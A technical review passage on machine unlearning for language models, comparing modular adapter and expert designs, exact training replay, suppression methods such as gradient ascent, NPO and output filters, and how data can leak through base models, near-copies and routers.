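FlexOlmo's experts are full-sized feed-forward networks, not adapters. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) converted them into adapters without further training. They subtracted the public model's version of each matrix from the expert's, leaving only what the owner's data had changed, and approximated the difference by a low-rank product, as in LoRA. Their combined model scored 47.18 on average with 10.75 billion parameters, while the original, with six owners' experts, scored 45.46 with 33.27 billion. They chose each adapter's rank by its scores on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates their model's score. Even so, a much smaller module seems to hold most of what an expert adds. Deleting the adapter removes just as much as deleting the full expert, because the public model is still frozen and each adapter still derives from one owner's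 data.

Other successors have unfrozen some of the shared layers to improve performance. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, some of FlexOlmo's developers (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) tried to extend the method to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length. They found that freezing everything except the expert no longer worked. An expert for tool use scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen, barely above the 19.6 it started from, and 46.4 when they also trained the layers that read and write tokens. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, required changes to the attention layers too.

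Their system, BAR, therefore lets each expert's training change the shared layers and then averages the different versions. It also trains the router on a sample of every domain's data. The resulting model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on all the data. BAR is designed to let a developer upgrade one skill at a time, and it does that well. But deleting the code expert's file would leave the code data's influence in the averaged layers and in the router. A developer who had kept each expert's version of the shared layers could still remove that influence exactly, by averaging again without the code version and retraining the small router on the other domains. This requires more than deleting a file, but far less computation than retraining the model.

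In *DistMoE*, Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026) make a similar compromise with a model that handles images as well as text. They argue that FlexOlmo's experts still drift apart, so that one owner's router scores are not comparable with another's. Here, each owner adjusts the public expert's row of the router using a mixture of public and private data, and the combined model uses the average of these rows. Every owner's data therefore slightly influences the public row, which FlexOlmo kept frozen. They claim only that excluding an expert disables its influence when the model runs, and they note that keeping data with its owner does not formally guarantee privacy.

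*MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) finishes by training the router and all the experts together on public documents that resemble the owners' data. The owners share no private text at this stage, but each expert adjusts to outputs that depend on the others' private data, an indirect influence like the one in gradient routing. Deleting one expert afterwards leaves the others adapted to its outputs.

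*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), from a different line of work at the Allen Institute, does not divide experts by owner. It trains all the experts jointly but requires every token in a document to use the same limited pool of them. Groups of experts then come to specialise in subjects such as maths or health, and an operator can save memory by keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts, which lowers performance by about one percentage point. This would not help an owner who wants to withdraw their data, because any expert may have learned from any owner's documents.

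### A directory for each user

A service with millions of customers cannot give each one a full-sized expert. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, April 2026), a proposal from Microsoft AI, instead gives each user a directory of 2 to 5 megabytes, which is supposed to contain everything the system has learned about that user.

The system has three layers. The bottom layer is a frozen base model. The second layer consists of four shared LoRA adapters, for security, code, data and general questions, which the researchers trained on public or synthetic datasets with no user data. The third layer is the user's directory, which contains three things.

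- The routing bias is a list of four numbers, one for each shared adapter, that records which subjects the user tends to ask about. For each query, a separate classifier assigns weights to the four adapters. The system adds half the user's number to each weight, replaces any negative result with zero, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the classifier gives the code adapter 0.3 and the user's number for code is 0.4, the weight becomes 0.5 before rescaling.
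- The steering vectors capture style, such as how formal or technical the answers should be. The researchers compute them by contrasting the model's internal signals for answers the user would and would not like, and the system adds them to the signals at three layers while it generates text.
- The personal LoRA adapter has a rank of only 4. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, while the base model and the shared adapters stay frozen.

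The system answers a query by combining the weighted shared adapters and the personal adapter into one temporary adapter, applying the steering vectors, and generating the text. The temporary adapter contains the user's data in merged form, so an operator who caches it for speed creates a second copy that also needs to be deleted.

Schneider and colleagues' main principle is that the shared components must never contain information about users, so removing a user's directory is necessary and sufficient to remove that user from the system that generates answers. Chat logs and the preference pairs used in training are outside that system, and the operator has to delete them separately. The operator has a practical reason to keep the pairs, because the personal adapters don't work with a new base model and have to be retrained after a switch.

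The researchers tested the design on two models, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. They invented four users: a security expert, a casual programmer, a data analyst and a general user. The routing bias moved the adapter weights by 0.05 to 0.09 on average. Phi's answers contained an average of 1.7 of the user's style keywords, and Llama's contained 0.6. The personalised answers shared 24% to 32% of their words with unpersonalised ones, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how much two unpersonalised answers to the same question would differ.

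One user's directory had almost no measurable effect on another user's answers, as expected, because the system never loads the two together. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the easiest case, with each user interested in a different subject, and that they have not tested the system with real people. They also point out a new risk, which is that the directory collects in one place what an attacker would otherwise have to extract from shared weights. Both base models are public, so a thief might be able to load a stolen directory on their own copy of the model.

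### Deleting a user

The deletion protocol has three steps: verify, delete and log. Verification comes first because deletion is irreversible. It can be done before deletion because running the system without loading the directory is equivalent to running it after the directory has been deleted.

In the first step, the operator leaves the directory unloaded and generates answers to general questions that have nothing to do with the user. It then counts how often each token appears and compares the frequencies with those in a stored baseline, which comes from the base model and shared adapters alone. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

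D(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the frequency of token v in the new answers and q(v) its frequency in the baseline. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and is zero if the frequencies are identical.

In practice the divergence is never zero, because the model chooses tokens partly at random, so two answers to the same question differ. The researchers therefore estimate a noise level from the divergence among unpersonalised answers, and set the threshold at twice that level or 0.15 nats, whichever is higher. The noise level was about 0.15 nats for every question and user, so the threshold was about 0.30 nats.

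If the check passes, the operator overwrites the files in the directory with zeros and removes them. Finally, the operator records the deletion, the time and the result of the check.

### What the divergence check can detect

Schneider and colleagues made 476 comparisons with Phi, of which 82% passed, and 490 with Llama, of which 89% passed. The average divergence was 0.22 nats for Phi and 0.21 nats for Llama. They attribute the failures to answers that happened to vary more than usual. They also tried other multipliers and found that the pass rate depends heavily on which one is used.

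| Threshold as a multiple of the noise level | Approximate threshold in nats | Passed, Phi-3.5-mini | Passed, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 24% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 51% | 60% |
| 2.0 (used in the protocol) | 0.30 | 82% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 93% | 98% |
| 3.0 | 0.45 | 97% | 99% |

Oddly, only about a fifth of the comparisons in the top row fell below 0.15 nats. If that is the typical divergence between two unpersonalised answers, and removing the directory makes the system unpersonalised, about half should have fallen below it. User data is an unlikely explanation, since the invented users' data never entered the shared weights. More probably, the researchers sampled the baseline differently from the answers they used to estimate the noise. Either way, the noise level is not a good guide to how much divergence to expect after a clean deletion, although the protocol uses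 it for that purpose.

The table shows no gap between successes and failures at 0.30 nats, although the researchers also describe them as two separate groups with nothing ambiguous between them. The results divide at 0.30 because the researchers set the threshold there. Many failures lay just above it, and raising the threshold to 0.38 turns another 11% of the Phi comparisons and 9% of the Llama ones into passes.

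A useful check also has to fail when the directory is still in use. The reported divergence covers only answers generated without it. If personalised answers to these general questions also had a divergence of around 0.25 nats, the check would pass whether or not the system had stopped using the directory. A comparison with the directory loaded would settle this and would be easy to run.

Even with better calibration, the check could not detect a user's data in the base model or shared adapters. It compares answers generated with the directory unloaded against a baseline, and both come from the same base model and shared adapters. If a user's messages had mistakenly ended up in the training data for the shared code adapter, the adapter's memory of them would affect both sets of answers equally. The divergence would be no higher than before, and the check would pass however much the adapter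 had memorised.

Finding such a leak requires a different baseline, a reference model whose shared adapters never trained on the user's data. The choice of comparison matters. In one test in *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), even a model retrained without the deleted records failed a standard measure of forgetting, because the comparison texts were unsuitable. The divergence check, if it is sensitive enough, can catch an operational failure, such as a server that continues to load the directory or to use a cached copy of the merged adapter.

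Schneider and colleagues largely accept this. They call the check "a sanity check" and say that the guarantee comes from the invariant, since the user's information was only ever in the directory and the directory is gone. This defence is reasonable, and the same argument supports SISA and FlexOlmo. But the pass rates of 82% and 89% add almost nothing to the case for deletion, because they would have been much the same if the invariant had been broken. Someone who doubts that the invariant held in a real service would need training records showing what the shared adapters were trained on.

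The doubt is more pressing because the researchers next propose updating the shared adapters with data from users' conversations, under differential privacy. Deleting a directory would then leave a small, bounded influence in the shared weights, whereas the original design is meant to leave none. They note that they have not yet established under what conditions the privacy bound would be strong, or measured how much it would reduce performance. The divergence check could not detect this influence, because the updated adapters would be on both sides of the comparison.

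### How much of a user's adapter is personal

There is a commercial reason to train the shared parts on users' data, because people's preferences overlap and separate adapters have to relearn the same things for each person. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, measured this overlap by looking for a few common directions in the changes that different users' separately trained adapters made to the model. They found that 32 directions, 0.8% of the number available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in the adapters of users held out of the analysis, compared with 0.78% for 32 random directions.

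The LINEUP system learns a bank of shared low-rank components from one group of users. For a new user, it selects and weights these components according to the user's history and current question, then fits eight parameters to that user, compared with 4.19 million in each private adapter it replaces. LINEUP beat eight alternatives, including private adapters, on all 12 measures across six personalisation tasks, and kept its advantage for users with little history.

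Deleting a new user's data is even simpler than in the Separable Expert Architecture, since it only requires erasing eight numbers and the stored history. Deletion is harder for people whose data trained the shared components. In the experiments, they were a separate group from the users who received personalised answers, but a company would probably recruit them from among its own customers. Erasing such a customer's eight numbers would leave everything the shared components had learned from that customer's data. To remove that, the company would have to retrain the components without the data or try to alter the existing ones.

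## Recomputing or suppressing when data is already in the shared weights

A company that trained shared components on its customers' data has no module to delete when one of them leaves. The developers of most deployed language models are in the same position, because they trained one network on all their data. As Bogen and colleagues explain, exact removal methods that need less computation than full retraining typically depend on special procedures during the original training, so developers can't apply them to a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. They can either retrain the model without the forget set or leave the data's influence in place and control what the model produces.

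### Replaying a run without the deleted text

Retraining from the beginning removes a document's influence however widely it has spread, but takes about as much computation as the original training. Abdullah X proposes making training exactly repeatable, then repeating only the part that came after the deleted text first appeared. Databases recover from crashes in a similar way, by loading a saved copy and repeating the logged operations.

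The developer has to prepare for this before training starts. For every microbatch, the small group of examples that the hardware processes at once, the system writes a 32-byte record containing a fingerprint of the examples' identifiers in order, the random seed, the learning rate and the optimiser's step number, but none of the text. A log of 800,000 records takes up about 26 megabytes. The developer also saves checkpoints, which include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each checkpoint takes up about 13 gigabytes.

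When a request arrives, the developer finds every appearance of the affected examples in the log and loads the last checkpoint saved before the first one. Replaying from a later checkpoint would not reproduce a clean retraining, because that checkpoint was already trained on some of the deleted examples. When Abdullah X did this in an early test on a toy model, the replayed weights differed from those of a clean retraining by up to 0.029.

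The developer then replaces each affected example in the stored training data with a dummy row. The dummy rows have zero weight in the loss, so the model learns nothing from them, but they keep every batch the same size and every other example in its original position. Without them, the remaining examples might receive different random numbers, or the hardware might add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny differences would build up over thousands of steps. Finally, the system repeats the rest of the training with the recorded seeds and learning rates.

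To check the result, Abdullah X trained each model separately with the same examples given zero weight, and compared the outcome with the replay. The weights and the optimiser's state matched bit for bit, which is stronger evidence of removal than any test of a model's behaviour could give. This held for all three models tested: Pythia 160M with four patterns of deletion, Pythia 2.8B with a random 5% of the examples deleted, and Llama 3.2 1B.

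The recomputed model matches a reference model trained on the original schedule, with gaps where the deleted examples were. A developer who retrained from scratch on the remaining examples would pack them into full batches and get different weights, though neither model would have learned anything from the deleted examples.

The small scale of the experiments is a more serious limitation. All three involved further training of a finished model on a single GPU, using Wikipedia text for the Pythia models and TOFU's text about invented authors for Llama. None replayed a model's original training, and each handled a single request.

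Large models train on thousands of processors, and the order in which their results arrive can vary from run to run. Other researchers are solving this problem, mostly to make training runs easier to check or recover. *OPEN-1B* (2026) fixes the arithmetic and the order of the data so that a single consumer device can replay a cluster's run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a log of which groups of machines contributed to each update, which allows an identical replay even if some machines failed during the original run. *ReplayAudit* (2026) exactly replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

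*DASH* (2026) reports that repeatable training can process up to 37.9% less data than non-repeatable training in the same time, although better scheduling recovers part of the loss. The paper also describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, so some developers may already accept the slowdown for other reasons.

### How much of the run the developer must repeat

Replay saves only the steps before the first affected example. Suppose that affected examples appear at m random points in the run. These points divide the run into m + 1 stretches with the same average length, so the first one comes, on average, 1/(m + 1) of the way through. The developer has to repeat the rest, which is

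m/(m + 1)

of the run. With one affected point, this is half the run on average. With nine it is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%. In the Pythia 2.8B experiment, the replay took 3,136 seconds, hardly less than the 3,183 seconds of the original run.

Nine requests can easily affect more than nine data points, because one person may have written several documents, and each document may have near-copies that also need to be removed. Training for several passes over the data also increases the share of the run that must be repeated. If a developer trains for three passes, every document first appears during the first pass, so even a single request requires repeating five-sixths of the run on average.

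Bourtoule and colleagues' estimated rate of deletion requests implies about a thousand requests for a corpus of a billion documents. Even if the developer handled them together, replay would repeat 99.9% of the pretraining run, so it would save little compared with starting again.

Handling removal requests in batches saves more computation than replaying part of the training run for each one. A replay never takes longer than the full run, so a developer who handles a year's requests together needs at most one extra training run a year, though the people who made the requests might wait many months. A developer could also put the text that people are most likely to withdraw at the end of the run. If all of it came in the last tenth, no request to remove it would require repeating much more than a tenth of the run. Replay suits fine-tuning data better than pretraining data because fine-tuning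 data already comes at the end.

With replay, the developer trains one ordinary model on all the data instead of dividing it into shards, so accuracy doesn't suffer and each query runs through only one model. But the developer has to keep the log from the start, and has to keep all the remaining training data for as long as people can request deletions.

The first version of Abdullah X's system used replay only when no method requiring less computation would work. It also trained separate adapters for different cohorts, or groups, of data over a frozen base model. If all the affected text was confined to these adapters, the operator would delete them. The deletion counted as exact removal only if the base model had stayed completely frozen and nobody had merged the adapters into it. For urgent requests, the system made an approximate change to the weights, tested the result, and used replay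 if the model failed the test.

That version also proposed combining accumulated adapters into one to speed up queries. After combining them, an operator would need the original separate adapters to delete one cohort's data, as they would after merging an adapter into the base model.

### Training the model away from the text

Suppression is much cheaper than replay and works on any finished model, including one whose developer kept no log. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective on the forget set. If p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x, gradient ascent minimises

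L_GA(θ) = log p_θ(y | x),

averaged over the forget set, which makes the text less and less likely.

This loss has no lower limit, since log p_θ falls towards negative infinity as the probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simple classifier, in which the size of each update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Ordinary training raises p towards 1, so the updates shrink, but gradient ascent lowers p towards 0, so the updates approach their maximum size and continue long after the model has stopped giving the answer. On TOFU, gradient ascent soon reduced the model's general ability to zero, and the model produced gibberish.

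Their alternative, negative preference optimisation or NPO, adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. NPO uses only the rejected answers, which here are the texts in the forget set. Let ρ be the probability that the model now gives to a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) log(1 + ρ^β),

again averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its updates point in the same direction as those of gradient ascent, multiplied by

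2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β).

At the start, ρ is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β = 1, the multiplier drops to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. The model therefore largely stops changing in response to text it is already unlikely to produce. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Developers usually combine either loss with a second term that rewards the model for predicting other text well. Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO could make a model forget half of TOFU's authors with reasonable results, while earlier methods had struggled with a tenth.

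Researchers disagree about whether gradient ascent counts as removal. *SoK* classifies methods by intention and counts gradient ascent as removal because the method is meant to reverse what the model learned. Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression because it acts on the probabilities of particular outputs and does not guarantee that the result matches a retrained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also puts most gradient-based methods at the weakest of its three levels, where the model stops producing the content under ordinary prompts but may still contain it.

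The way training works supports Yoon and colleagues' view. The original updates depended on the weights at the time, and every later update built on them. A backward step from the finished weights goes in a different direction, so it doesn't reverse the original updates.

### Filtering what comes out

A filter leaves the weights unchanged and checks the text before the user sees it. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a strict version called MemFree decoding. The operator chooses a length n and stores every sequence of n tokens in the training data. Before the model produces a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a stored sequence. If it would, the filter sets the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and the model has to choose another. A small n would block common phrases,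 but raising n lets longer copied passages through.

The operator stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a match by mistake but never misses a real one. At a false-match rate of 1%, it needs about 9.6 bits per sequence, so ten billion sequences take up around 12 gigabytes.

Unlike gradient ascent or NPO, this method guarantees that the service will never output n tokens in a row from the stored text. But *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that near-copies still get through. The paper gives GitHub's programming assistant Copilot as an example of a product with such a filter.

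The filter also reveals something about the training data, because any sequence of n tokens that the service outputs can't have been in it. If an outsider asks the model to repeat a passage and it keeps changing a word, the passage was probably in the data. When someone wants a document erased, the operator has to keep a fingerprint of it to block it, and the blocking may confirm to outsiders that the document was in the training data.

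### Adapters that suppress content

Wang and colleagues' adapter shows how precisely an operator can target suppression. It pushes the model's internal signals for the forget set towards their opposite, and null-space projection protects other text by limiting the directions in which the adapter can change those signals.

Let H be a matrix whose columns are the internal signals that the text to be kept produces at one layer. A change ΔU to the adapter does not affect these signals if ΔU H = 0. This is rarely possible exactly, so the researchers use the eigenvalues of HHᵀ to measure how heavily the kept text uses each direction. They then restrict the adapter to directions whose eigenvalue is below a threshold γ. This limits the disturbance to the kept signals to at most √γ times the size of the change, or a tenth at their setting of γ = 0.01. If the forget set uses only the same directions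 as the kept text, no permitted change can affect it, so the protection also prevents forgetting.

They compared this adapter with other methods by removing ten of TOFU's 200 invented authors from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares a model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the ten authors. A value near 1 means the test finds no difference. The other two columns give the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

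| Model | Forget quality | Overlap, removed authors | Overlap, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Null-space adapter | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The null-space adapter came closest to the retrained model, and it damaged the model's knowledge of other authors much less than gradient ascent or NPO did. But the test still distinguished the adapted model from the retrained one with near certainty. NPO performed much worse here than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest, perhaps because the two groups used different models and settings.

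Forget quality is comparable only between models that have forgotten the same authors. When the task was to remove two authors instead of ten, even the original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.0005. The test is less likely to detect a difference with fewer questions.

In the two-author task, on a smaller model, the null-space adapter scored 0.054, just above the usual threshold for a detectable difference. Its answers about the removed authors had an overlap of 0.32 with the correct answers, compared with 0.44 for the retrained model. The adapter therefore suppressed more than retraining removed. A benchmark that rewards low overlap would count this as a success.

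Such an adapter hides content only while it is attached, and some systems detach adapters as part of normal operation. In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested how a series of removal requests affects models that handle images and text. The requests covered 127 well-known people, films, buildings and other subjects. Their system trains a LoRA adapter for each group of subjects to make the model refuse questions about them. A large commercial model acts as a router, identifying the subject of each query and checking it against a list. The system applies the matching adapter if the subject is on the list. Otherwise, or if the identification is uncertain, the original model answers.

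After four rounds of requests on a model with 7 billion parameters, this system still had a forget quality of 1.00 for the first group and scored 0.93 for correct answers about subjects it was meant to remember. Gradient ascent's forget quality for the first group fell from 0.38 to 0.01. NPO's fell from 0.42 to 0.005 after the second round. Each adapter took about 11 minutes to train and 170 megabytes to store. The router added about two seconds to a query, and applying an adapter from memory added about four more.

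Forget quality means something different here than in TOFU. Another language model grades the answers, giving full marks for a well-phrased refusal and none for a wrong answer. The low scores for gradient ascent and NPO therefore don't show that the forgotten knowledge had returned, since the models' ability to answer other questions had also collapsed. The scoring favours a system trained to refuse, and a model retrained without the material could score badly because it might guess instead of refusing.

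The more important weakness is that the base model never changes, so a single routing mistake is enough to expose the data still in its weights. With GPT-4o as the router, forget quality for one group of subjects fell from 0.99 to 0.81. The system withstood prompts designed to overcome refusals, scoring 0.95 or higher. Disguising the subject might work better, because the system treats uncertain cases as safe. The operator also has to keep a list of everything the model is supposed to have forgotten, including the names of any people who asked for their data to be removed.

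Merging the adapters would remove the dependence on a router. In *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2025), each data owner trains an adapter by gradient ascent on its own text and sends only the adapter to the operator, who combines all the adapters into one update. When the researchers simply added the adapters together in a test on TOFU, the score for the forgotten authors fell to 39%, but the score for authors the model should have remembered was only 40%. Their more careful way of combining adapters gave 52% for the forgotten authors and 64% for the others.

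### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are separate goals, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a model retrained without any document containing a certain phone number could still generate that number, because it would have learned the format from other phone numbers.

Their health example is more worrying. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user then gives the model the person's address and a few other details, and the model correctly infers that the person has an illness from what it learned about the others. The model reveals something private even though the removal was exact. Deleting a personal adapter wouldn't prevent this either, since the inference doesn't depend on the adapter.

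A developer who removes data to prevent an output also has to decide how much to remove. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might prevent the output, but it would ruin the model for other purposes. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose training data contains no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but does include personal photographs in which he appears.

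Suppression has the opposite problem, because it often depends on keeping the information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, and its developer probably trained it on pictures of him. The operator could remove him from the image model, but removing him from the whole service would mean giving up the filter.

Blocking particular answers would not remove a general skill that the model may have learned from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The developer could make the model refuse every question in that dataset, and it would still be better at mathematics than before. Exact unlearning would remove whatever skill the model gained from those solutions. A method designed to preserve that skill might be useful, but Yoon and colleagues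 would not call it unlearning, because using the word for both aims would let a developer promise to delete data and then only make the model refuse questions about it.

### Whether it is enough not to answer

One reply is that the harm comes from outputs. Someone whose address is in the training data is harmed when a stranger obtains it, not by the slight change it made to the model's weights. Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing disclosure is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs.

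Suppression may serve that person better than removal. An exactly retrained model can still give the address if another website in its training data included it, or it may have learned too little about the person and generate something false, which could be worse than the truth. A refusal avoids both problems. Yoon and colleagues answer that unlearning guarantees neither accuracy nor silence, and that an operator who wants either should adopt a separate policy and test it separately. This keeps the terms clear, but it also implies that removal alone may not give people what they wanted.

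The argument that suppressing outputs is enough is much weaker when the complaint is that the data was used for training. A company whose mathematical solutions were used to train a competitor's model gains little from a promise that the model will never repeat them. The argument also fails if the suppression is unreliable, and researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten content by rephrasing a question or training the model a little further.

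How well suppression works also depends on who controls the model. An operator that keeps the weights private can check every answer and correct the filter when it fails. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter or detach the adapter.

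## Whether the content was only in the removed adapter

Deleting an adapter achieves exact removal only if the forget set never influenced any component that remains. The base model, the other adapters, the router and any later model still in use must all be what they would have been without that data.

An operator can check whether the content was only in the removed adapter by tracing each component's inputs, which include training text, starting weights, the outputs of other models, and choices such as which documents to use. A component descends from the forget set if any of its inputs belongs to the forget set or descends from it. Deleting every descendant is enough for exact removal. It may not be necessary, because some descendants would have been the same without the data, as ERASE's rounded cluster centres usually are.

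For the content to be only in the adapter, the adapter must not influence the base model, though the base model may influence the adapter. Schneider and colleagues note that in the Separable Expert Architecture, a user's adapter reflects the shared model it trained against, but no user data flows back into that model.

### Text the base model had already seen

AdapterSwap may fail this condition. Its documents came from C4, a public collection of web pages. Falcon's training data was also mainly web pages, and the training data for the other three base models probably included a lot of web text. Fleshman and Van Durme report no check for overlap, so a base model may have learned from a page that they removed from its adapter.

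Their results suggest that the base models could not recite most of the pages. The perplexity scores after removal correspond to a typical probability of 1 in 12 to 1 in 26 for each correct token. But these scores are averages, so the models could still have memorised a few pages, and a page can influence a model that can't recite it.

Separately built web collections often share text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, a 2025 study of multilingual training data, found that C4 and a newer collection, FineWeb-2, shared 660 million tokens in Arabic, 760 million in Turkish and 460 million in Hindi. The largest overlap was 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish, between two collections that independent teams had made from the same web snapshots. A collection of PDFs shared almost nothing with the other Arabic sources. A base model may therefore well contain a newspaper's open archive but is unlikely to contain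 a hospital's private records.

Shi and colleagues trained FlexOlmo's public model themselves and kept the owners' datasets out of it. However, the public text and the news dataset both came from one web collection, DCLM-Baseline, which they divided with a classifier that picked out news articles. If a blog had copied an article, the classifier might have put the original in the news dataset and the copy in the public one. *Zyda-2* (2024) reports that DCLM's makers had removed duplicates only within each of ten separate parts, and that one group of nearly a million duplicates, apparently advertisements, remained. Shi and colleagues give no figure for copies that ended up in both the public and news datasets.

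The best remedy is to search the base model's training data for the sensitive text and remove it before training. This requires access to that data, which many developers of open-weight models don't publish. An operator can also choose a base model that finished training before the text was written, though this means using an older model. Overlap found after training takes much more compute to fix. FlexOlmo's public model took three days to train on 512 GPUs, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. If its developers had to retrain it, every owner would then have to retrain an expert to match.

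### Copies in other adapters' data

A forget set is a list of training examples to remove, but the same text may also appear in examples that are not on the list. If two publishers hold the same article and one withdraws, deleting that publisher's adapter removes its copy exactly, but the model may still reproduce the article from the other publisher's adapter.

Searching for identical text does not find all the copies. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so about 152,000 times. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the training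 data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

The researchers searched the original training data for text resembling a random sample of these sequences and found near-copies of every one. One sequence was a standard definition of dyslexia, and others were page templates in which only a surname or book title changed. The new model still reproduces many of the deleted sequences, even though it counts as a perfect reference model for them.

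Near-copies may also explain why FlexOlmo's public model reproduced a few maths documents without having trained on the maths dataset. Shi and colleagues, citing Liu and colleagues, attributed these cases to predictable wording alone.

Near-copies also reinforce one another. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented passages of 100 tokens into 100 books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then tested whether the model's loss could distinguish the inserted passages from similar ones not used in training. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the test ranks an inserted passage above an unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

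| How each passage appeared in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Once | 0.59 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies, each with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies, each with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

The original was always present, so this experiment doesn't show what would remain if a developer deleted the original and kept only the altered copies. Liu and colleagues' retraining comes closer to that case.

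Many developers remove duplicates by looking for identical runs of at least 50 tokens, so four evenly spaced changes to a 100-token passage are enough to avoid detection. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile, a widely used training collection, also had a near-copy with no more than four tokens changed.

Stricter filtering finds more copies but discards more unrelated text. When Liu and colleagues removed all text that shared any run of five tokens with a listed sequence, the new model completed only about 1% of the list, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter removed 31% of the training data, compared with 1.6% for a ten-token filter and 0.05% for exact matching. A single person's request would involve far fewer sequences, so even a strict filter would discard much less.

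A developer who replaces the deleted text also has to check that the replacements don't contain the same content. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed 1,000 memorised sequences from a model's training data and drew substitutes only from text without those sequences, so that no later step would put them back.

Searching a whole collection for near-copies takes a lot of computation. According to *FOLD* (2026), it is difficult to pick out likely matches from terabytes of text that keep growing, and then compare them quickly. The search is even harder in FlexOlmo because the data owners do not show one another their data. They could exchange compact fingerprints of their documents, but this would reveal which documents they had in common.

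Even when the operator finds all the copies, removing them can mean retraining many adapters. If ten copies were scattered at random over 20 adapters, about eight adapters would need retraining, by the same formula as for separate requests. Another owner may also have a right to keep its copy.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) provides a related measurement of leakage, within a single model. It reserves some of the model's parameters for text that the developer may want to remove, and trains the model so that what it learns from labelled examples of this text is stored there. The researchers left some of the text unlabelled, as a developer might by mistake, and estimated how much of it the rest of the model learned. With 144 million tokens unlabelled, the rest of the model predicted such text as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of about 0.7%. In the largest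 model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the text unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

These low figures probably don't carry over to separate adapters, because the single model had learned to direct similar text to the reserved parameters even without a label. Separate adapters have no such mechanism, so another owner's adapter trains fully on its own copy of the text.

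Schneider and colleagues' test of isolation between users doesn't measure this problem either, because their invented users had no subjects in common.

### Traces in routers

AdapterSwap builds its router from samples of every owner's documents. A separate model turns each sample into a list of 768 numbers. Linear discriminant analysis then shortens each list in a way that separates the groups of documents as well as possible. AdapterSwap fits one bell-shaped distribution to each group and ranks the adapters for each query by how well their distributions match the query.

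Deleting a group's distribution doesn't remove all of the group's influence, because its samples also helped determine the reduction step that the router uses for every other group. Retraining only the affected adapter, as Fleshman and Van Durme propose, could miss a withdrawn document entirely. They took the router's samples from documents held out of adapter training, so the router may be the only component such a document influenced.

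One document usually leaves only a slight trace in the router. If n samples determine the centre of a distribution, removing one moves the centre by 1/(n − 1) of that sample's distance from it, or about 0.1% with 1,000 samples. Such a small shift is unlikely to reveal the document's wording, but the router still differs from one built without the document.

Refitting the router on the remaining samples solves the problem, and Fleshman and Van Durme say this takes little compute. But the operator has to keep those samples, or the numbers computed from them, for as long as deletions are possible, and must remove withdrawn documents from this additional store of owners' data.

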